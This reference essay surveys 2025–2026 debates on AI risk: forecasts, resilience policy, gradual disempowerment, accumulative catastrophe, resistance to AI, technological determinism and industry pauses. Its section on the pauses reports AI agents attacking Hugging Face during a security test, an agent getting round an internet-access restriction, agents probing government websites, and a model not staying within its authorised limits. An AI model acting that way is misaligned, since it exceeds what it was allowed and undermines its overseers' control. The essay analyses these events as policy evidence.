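It is less clear that this has made AI progress faster. The research institute Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The rate was nearly the same from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, at about 16 points a year. In July, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind unpublished research papers, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. This test covered only two papers, and if ideas are getting harder to find, the index's rise would have slowed without AI's help. So far, though, the laboratories have seen the rapid adoption that *AI 2027* describes but not the explosion in capability.

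### Resilience and restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor think harm mostly arises when people use AI, so they want governments to concentrate on that stage. They favour resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. For example, filters and safer browsers work better against fraudulent emails than trying to build a model that can write only honest ones. They oppose nonproliferation, or keeping powerful AI in few hands, because it relies on a single barrier and concentrates power in the companies that develop the AI. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, their case against drastic measures doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

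Slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from misuse. The journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the economy but not their view of the dangers. They acknowledged in their reply that May, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers can use a new model on the day it appears, while the hospital may need a year to approve better software.

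They therefore argue against restriction on other grounds. They point out that programs have been better than unaided humans at finding software flaws for years, and that defenders benefited from free access to them. They also think a restriction would gain little time, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, they say, although the scarcity of advanced chips comes close.

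Delaying the release of a dangerous model by a few months may be worthwhile if defenders use the time. Suppose 1,000 hospitals are vulnerable to a new kind of attack and 100 repair their systems each month. A six-month delay would protect 600 hospitals. If none made repairs, the delay would protect nobody in the end. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this reasoning for modest measures, such as testing a model before release, but consider resilience more urgent.

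If organisations are slow to change how they work, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue, they will also be slow to build the resilience the two recommend. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they admit that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the American government is bad at all this. They conclude that it should improve, which is sensible, but that may take longer than the release of the next few models. The AI Futures Project adds that such defences suit today's AI but would fail against a superintelligence, much as a good password fails against a national intelligence agency.

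### Disagreements about history

Better measurements would settle only part of this dispute. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini argue that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree largely about how technology has changed in the past. They identify three questions that science can't settle: whether a machine can be intelligent and how anyone would know, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether innovations will outpace bottlenecks.

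Kokotajlo largely agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about intelligence, since all three expect AI to be able to do most mental work in the long run. They disagree sharply about how far ahead to predict, and a longer history of AI benchmarks would not settle the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to describe what comes after the world they foresee, because nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have predicted electricity. Kokotajlo's group reply that people regularly regret not having prepared for distant problems, such as antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

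Long extrapolations have a poor record. Fisher and Severini recall that in the 1900s the historian Henry Adams inferred a law of accelerating progress from the rising use of coal. He concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Surveys of experts may only hide the assumption that a trend will continue. Bostrom relied on a survey in *Superintelligence* to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, but only 31% of those approached had replied, and about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run.

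On bottlenecks, Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, research effort would have to grow by about 5.5% a year to keep progress steady. AI that added nine times the current research effort would raise the total tenfold, offsetting about 43 years of decline. Progress would then slow again if the supply of such AI stopped growing, but would accelerate if it kept doubling every year or two, as *AI 2027* predicts. It isn't possible to tell which will happen from past research productivity, because that research was done by people.

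Some of the disagreement is about AI itself, and researchers can test that part by measuring how much data a model needs to learn a new job, how often it fails at ordinary errands, and whether laboratories that rely on AI make faster progress. According to the forum essay *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said he would change his view if a general personal assistant worked without special preparation in 2025 or 2026.

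Fisher and Severini argue that the belief that AGI is inevitable is partly self-fulfilling, because companies and governments that hold it each have a reason to race to build AGI first. They hope that admitting how uncertain the forecast is will give governments more room to choose.

Doubt about AGI may do little on its own to reduce the pressure on companies to race. Suppose a company would lose £100 billion if a rival built AGI first, and could avoid this by spending an extra £5 billion on a race. If it cares only about money, racing pays whenever it thinks the chance of AGI is above 5%, so even a very doubtful board would race. If the board expects adoption to take years, so that coming second would cost only £10 billion, racing pays only if the chance is above 50%. Belief in slow adoption could therefore reduce the pressure more than doubt about AGI does. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's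 customers already pay them tens of billions of dollars a year, so both companies would have a commercial reason to hurry even if nobody believed in AGI.

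## Inevitability, resistance and restraint in accounts of AI risk, 2025–2026

A company may race to build AGI because its directors believe somebody will build it anyway, and the same belief can make other people afraid. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev looked for assumptions that hopeful and fearful people share. They closely read MIRI's 2025 statement *The Problem*, Andreessen's manifesto, and DAIR's 2022 research philosophy. They asked what future each text describes, who wins and loses in it, what part science plays, and whether people can still change the outcome. They concluded that all three texts are deterministic.

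Three texts are very few to represent three camps, and Oldenburg and Papyshev call their findings a snapshot. People write manifestos to win support, so they tend to sound more certain in them than elsewhere. The answers are also interpretations that another reader might dispute.

They also call a camp deterministic even if, like MIRI and DAIR, it thinks people can still avert the future it fears. Their reading better supports the narrower criticism that each camp takes only one kind of remedy seriously: a global "off switch" for MIRI, free markets for Andreessen, and community-led research for DAIR. Someone who accepts one of these may overlook smaller measures, such as compensating people AI has already harmed.

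Oldenburg and Papyshev want governments to test rules on a small scale, watch what AI systems do, and revise the rules. This approach suits harms that people can notice and repair. Critics may object that nobody can learn by trial and error from a disaster that permanently ends human control. Oldenburg and Papyshev reply that most AI failures so far have been visible and limited. Other researchers are less reassured by this because they think a series of visible, limited changes could itself end in catastrophe.

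### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence step by step, even if every AI system did roughly what its owner asked. Most warnings about AI instead describe a machine that seizes power suddenly. The paper starts by observing that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also need people's work and cooperation, which gives rulers and employers a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. AI that replaced people would weaken both their ability to steer these systems and the systems' need for them.

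About 60% of US economic output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Firms produce what ordinary people want because ordinary people have wages to spend. If AI does the same work more cheaply, firms that keep human staff lose business to firms that don't. Less money then goes to workers, and firms have less reason to serve them. People may also stop training for jobs that they expect machines to take, which leaves employers with fewer skilled applicants and a stronger reason to automate. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task, so rising wages would not prove that workers were safe.

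In the milder outcome, people become richer but control less. If output grew twentyfold while the income people spend as they choose only doubled, they would be twice as rich but direct a tenth of the economy instead of all of it. In the worse outcome, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Owning shares in those companies might not protect people for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite a comparison with the English landed aristocracy, who began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. But many of those landowners stayed rich for generations, so their history fits the milder outcome better.

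Culture could change in a similar way. The harm that ideologies can do has been limited because one that killed its followers would eventually run out of people to spread it. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology without human followers. An early and mostly harmless example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. But people did most of the spreading, so Sydney shows only that AI can preserve a pattern of behaviour, not that a culture could survive without people.

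States depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that treats its citizens badly enough risks a revolution. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and had an automated police force would have much less to fear. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments tend to depend less on their citizens and answer to them less. Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969 and remained a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so Norway's example doesn't show what happens when a state needs none of these things.

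A healthy institution might be able to correct a failing one. Voters could, for example, tax AI companies to give everybody an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that people would then depend on the state just as the state was ceasing to depend on them. This is a good reason not to rely on redistribution alone, but it doesn't show that redistribution would fail. Pensioners depend heavily on the state, yet in many democracies they have great political influence because so many of them vote. They might have less influence, though, if the workers around them did not also hope to draw pensions.

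Kulveit and colleagues reject the optimists' assumptions that effects are separate and benefits are shared, but they assume that AI will keep improving until it outcompetes people in almost every role. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least fifty years, employers and governments will need people for at least that long.

Kulveit and colleagues are less consistent on inevitability. They expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps, because every limit means giving up something valuable, which gives firms and countries a reason to evade it. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, but also that people can still intervene.

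### How small harms could add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another slow route to catastrophe. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, which a superintelligent machine causes directly, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock brings it down. Institutions break down in her accumulative scenario, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario they may work efficiently but stop serving people.

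She analyses this as a sequence in which a disturbance begins in one place and spreads through the links between systems. It grows as each failure puts more strain on the next system, just as one failed power station can overload others. Beyond some threshold, a small extra strain changes the whole system in a way that people can't easily reverse.

Her main scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake recordings have made people distrust what they see and hear, and criminals can break into household devices. Attackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots begin. Governments need the public to believe their instructions, but years of manipulation have destroyed people's trust. Each country is busy with its own crisis, so nobody organises a common response, and regional conflicts grow into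 larger wars.

Whether harms accumulate like this depends on how quickly people repair the damage. Suppose a country starts with 100 points of resilience, loses six points a year to harms from AI, and restores five. After fifty years it has 50 points left, and a shock it could once have absorbed may destroy it. If it restores six points a year instead, it never weakens, although it suffers the same harms.

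Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The example also supports her critics, because world output fell by about 3% in 2020 and passed its earlier level the following year. The connections that carried the virus also carried vaccines, money and scientific results, so her argument holds only if damage spreads faster than help.

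If she is right, present harms could be early steps towards the later catastrophe, so people who work on bias or surveillance and people who work on extinction have less reason to disagree than they thought. She recommends that separate bodies monitor different sectors and share what they find, while a central authority watches the most advanced AI. This makes sense only if she thinks somebody could act on the warnings.

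### Jedlička on the missing resistance

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that in both scenarios society slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he distinguishes feedback that strengthens a change, as when a microphone is too near its loudspeaker, from feedback that opposes it, as in a thermostat. He claims that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, include only feedback that makes the harm worse.

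This criticism is too harsh. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and mentions citizens who resist surveillance, although in her example governments respond with more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, protests and revolutions, and explain why AI might make each of them less effective. They all consider resistance but expect it to fail. Jedlička is more convincing when he says that they give little attention to how people organise against a technology and when such efforts succeed.

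He begins with interpretation, because people act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. A sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it will fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, voters who blame AI for redundancies may demand restrictions even if bad management caused the redundancies. Interpretation can also work against restraint, as in the self-fulfilling race that Fisher and Severini describe.

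Jedlička expects two blocs to oppose each other: "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on AI, and people who have lost work or independence because of it. He thinks the second bloc may be better organised than earlier opponents of machines, because many of its members would be skilled professionals. Hollywood's writers had already gone on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI.

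His historical examples show that new machines provoke resistance, but not that resistance usually works. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and mill owners kept their machines. Farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s did better. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged that the machines did not return on the old scale. Farm labour was so cheap that many farmers lost little by giving up the machines, as one would expect from Dafoe's argument about competition.

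Jedlička also points to choices that become hard to reverse. In 1846 Parliament settled a dispute between British railway companies over the distance between the rails, and the choice affected engineers long afterwards. A developer's decision to publish a model's files is even harder to reverse, because nobody can recall the copies. But early choices can entrench a dangerous practice as firmly as a safety rule, so their persistence makes the future depend more on decisions without making it safer.

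Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere, because China, the European Union and the United States have such different institutions. Events in 2026 partly support him. China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect in July, and the South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom humanlike agents. The European Union, which he thinks may be better placed to absorb the shock of AI, instead postponed its requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

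Kulveit and colleagues can reply, as Dafoe might, that competition would erode these differences. A country that limited AI could still become much richer, and its people might think the sacrifice worthwhile, but if it grew more slowly than its rivals, it would gradually lose the power to protect its way of life.

The last mechanisms on Jedlička's list come from psychology. He cites a 2026 study in which children took only days to form strong bonds with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. People who grow up with such machines may defend them. But psychologists have found that people who feel somebody is taking away a freedom often want it more, a response called reactance. An AI companion that constantly gives advice might therefore make some users loyal and others rebellious.

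Jedlička calls the possible result a "social singularity". It requires only that enough people expect a machine to cross some threshold of ability, and that their reactions become strong enough to redirect AI development, whereas a technological singularity would require the machine itself. Governments frightened by a forecast of superintelligence could then prevent the forecast from coming true.

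The idea is useful because forecasters often forget that people read forecasts. But it is hard to test, because Jedlička doesn't say how strong a reaction has to be, so almost any large political change could count as a social singularity after the event. He acknowledges that he offers no complete predictive model, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for years before unrest suddenly interrupts them.

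### A toy model of resistance

The following model is this reference's own, and it leaves out almost everything except the point in dispute. Let *x* be the share of important decisions that AI makes, and let time run in years:

dx/dt = a·x(1 − x) − b·x

The first term describes adoption, which speeds up as more organisations use AI and others copy them, and slows down when few human decisions remain to be taken over. The second term describes resistance, in which people take decisions back from AI. The numbers *a* and *b* set the strength of each.

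With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, AI's share settles at 0.6, where adoption adds 0.12 a year (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4) and resistance removes the same amount (0.2 × 0.6). If the share rises above 0.6, resistance outweighs adoption and the share falls back.

Now suppose resistance weakens as AI spreads, because unions lose their bargaining power and governments no longer need their citizens. If b becomes 0.2(1 − x), the equation simplifies to

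dx/dt = 0.3·x(1 − x)

This is positive as long as people make any decisions, so AI's share rises towards 1. Jedlička's account of mobilisation suggests that resistance could instead grow as more people feel threatened. If b becomes 0.2(1 + 2x), AI's share settles at one third. The table shows all three cases, starting with AI making 1% of decisions.

| Years | Resistance grows | Resistance stays constant | Resistance weakens |
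|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 13% | 15% | 17% |
| 20 | 31% | 52% | 80% |
| 30 | 33% | 60% | 99% |

The three futures look almost identical after five years, although they end very differently. If the real world is like this, a few years of adoption figures can't show which future is unfolding. In the worst of the three, AI may already be making most decisions by the time the figures clearly differ. Researchers would learn more by measuring resistance directly, for instance by counting how often organisations that hand a task to AI later give it back to people.

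AI's share reaches 1 in the third case only because resistance disappears completely. If resistance could fall by no more than half, so that b = 0.2(1 − 0.5x), the share would settle at 0.75. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that people who make only a quarter of the decisions may already have lost control of the ones that matter most. The model can't be used to test this, because it gives all decisions equal weight.

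*Memetic Capture* (2026) gives a reason to expect resistance to weaken. People judge changes in their culture by values they learned from it. If AI gradually alters those values, people may never feel a loss, and so may never protest, boycott a product or vote for a change. This is plausible for slow changes in taste but difficult to test, because someone who holds this view can treat both silence and contentment as signs that AI has captured people's values.

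Resistance also appears to be growing. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) describes increasing public opposition to AI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody will notice a loss. However, the paper also argues that AI companies themselves cause much of the panic. It says that vague fear of a single thing called "AI" distracts from particular harms and helps the companies gain influence over regulation. In the model, *b* measures only resistance that takes decisions back from AI, so public anger could grow for years without changing *b*.

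### Mechanize and the tech tree

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims at "the full automation of the economy", argued in a 2025 blog post, *The future of AI is already written*, that trying to prevent full automation is futile. They reject the comparison of humanity to a ship's captain who can choose a course. They say that physical limits and economic incentives lead people to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever they decide, and they conclude that full automation is coming. Mechanize profits if people believe this, which is a reason to check the argument but not to reject it.

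The forum essay *Human agency at stake* separates the post's claim that people discover the "tech tree" rather than create it from its claim that they don't control which path they take through it. The term "tech tree" comes from strategy games, in which a player must invent some things before others become available.

Inventors often reach the same idea independently, which is good evidence for a version of the first claim. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers on the telephone at the same patent office on the same day in 1876. But the second claim doesn't follow. France and Italy had access to the same nuclear physics, yet France now gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, while Italy closed its last reactors by 1990 after a referendum. Mechanize could answer that Italy gave up little, since it could burn gas or import electricity, while a country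 that refused full automation would give up much more. That answer replaces a claim about all technology with one about competitive pressure, which can be strong or weak.

In October 2025 Drago replied in *Technocalvinism* that people can reject total determinism and still accept that technology has some momentum. He defended differential development, Bostrom's idea of bringing some technologies forward and holding others back. Kulveit also replied, although his scenario relies heavily on economic pressure. He accused Mechanize of ignoring the possibility that humanity could become better at acting together, and could then choose which technologies to develop and when. He admits that humanity isn't well coordinated now, but like Mechanize he extrapolates from trends, and he bases his hope partly on a trend towards more deliberate action.

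The dispute is partly about what counts as a different future. If a treaty delayed full automation by thirty years, Mechanize could say that the technology had still arrived, while Bostrom would say that the date matters too. A claim about the order of inventions does not establish whether such a delay is possible.

### Calls to slow down

Dario Amodei's statements in 2026 show that someone can believe a technology is coming and still want to choose its speed. In January he described humanity as entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", and doubted whether its institutions were mature enough for the power they were about to receive (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he was comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If institutions can't move faster, the remaining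 way to close the gap between them and AI is to slow AI down.

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dated 12 September, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate globally. Staff made a similar appeal in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that month that Anthropic had unilaterally committed to the evaluators, that Sam Altman had promised OpenAI would do the same, and that Elon Musk had written "Dario is right".

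These statements matter because they come from people who run competing companies and who each had a commercial reason to stay silent. But outside evaluators slow a company only if it acts on what they find. The second and third steps would directly affect the pace of AI, but no company can take them alone.

### The pauses

Some companies had already stopped part of their work. In July OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. In *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), Axios reported that OpenAI had responded by pausing the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment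 and security efforts*, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got round a restriction on its internet access during training on 20 September. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stop running them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. It reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal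 tests.

These decisions refute the strongest claim of inevitability, that a company in a race can never stop. OpenAI stopped valuable work without any public agreement that its rivals would do the same. The decisions also give some support to Jedlička, who thought the gradual scenarios lacked opposing feedback. They are examples of such feedback, because a company changed what it was doing after people reacted to an incident.

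These short pauses are much weaker evidence that the industry can slow down for long, because a short pause sets a company back only slightly. If the length of the tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, a company that stops completely for two weeks ends up about 8% behind where it would have been. A year-long pause would leave it behind by a factor of eight. A company might accept a two-week delay to avoid a scandal but not a delay of a year. Pausing to fix a fault can also be good business, as when a carmaker recalls a model with bad brakes and expects to sell more cars as a result.

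The rest of the industry didn't stop either. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, although Business Today reported that it was restricting access at first. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, but he also said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. If one company pauses and its customers move to another, AI may spread just as quickly.

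Competition has put pressure on Anthropic's own rules. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped this promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Dafoe's argument gives reason to expect this kind of change, because a company with close rivals loses most by stopping. Yet six months later, under the weaker promise, Anthropic briefly paused some of its work. Nobody has tested whether the earlier, stronger promise would have survived a long pause.

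A much better test would be for several rivals to stop together long enough to lose a lot of money. Governments could make that easier by requiring every company to stop, just as a tax could have spared Ann and Ben their wasted height treatments. OpenAI seemed to recognise this when, Reuters reported, it called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September. But a company may also want rules that burden smaller competitors more than itself, so the request alone doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted to slow down.

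### Trump's refusal

Axios reported in September that President Trump had rejected guardrails on AI, saying that the only one needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI and signed a voluntary accord with the heads of six technology companies, which no court can enforce. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies would use internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

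The president's refusal to slow AI makes a general slowdown less likely while he is in office, but it doesn't support Mechanize's claim that political choices make little difference to where technology goes. By promising not to slow AI, he treats its speed as something a government can change, and a later president could choose differently.

The United States and China took a small step towards cooperation. Axios reported that on 25 September the American government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. Talks alone don't slow AI development. But a country won't agree to pause if it fears that its rival will carry on in secret, and a channel for reporting accidents might be the start of a way for the two countries to check on each other.
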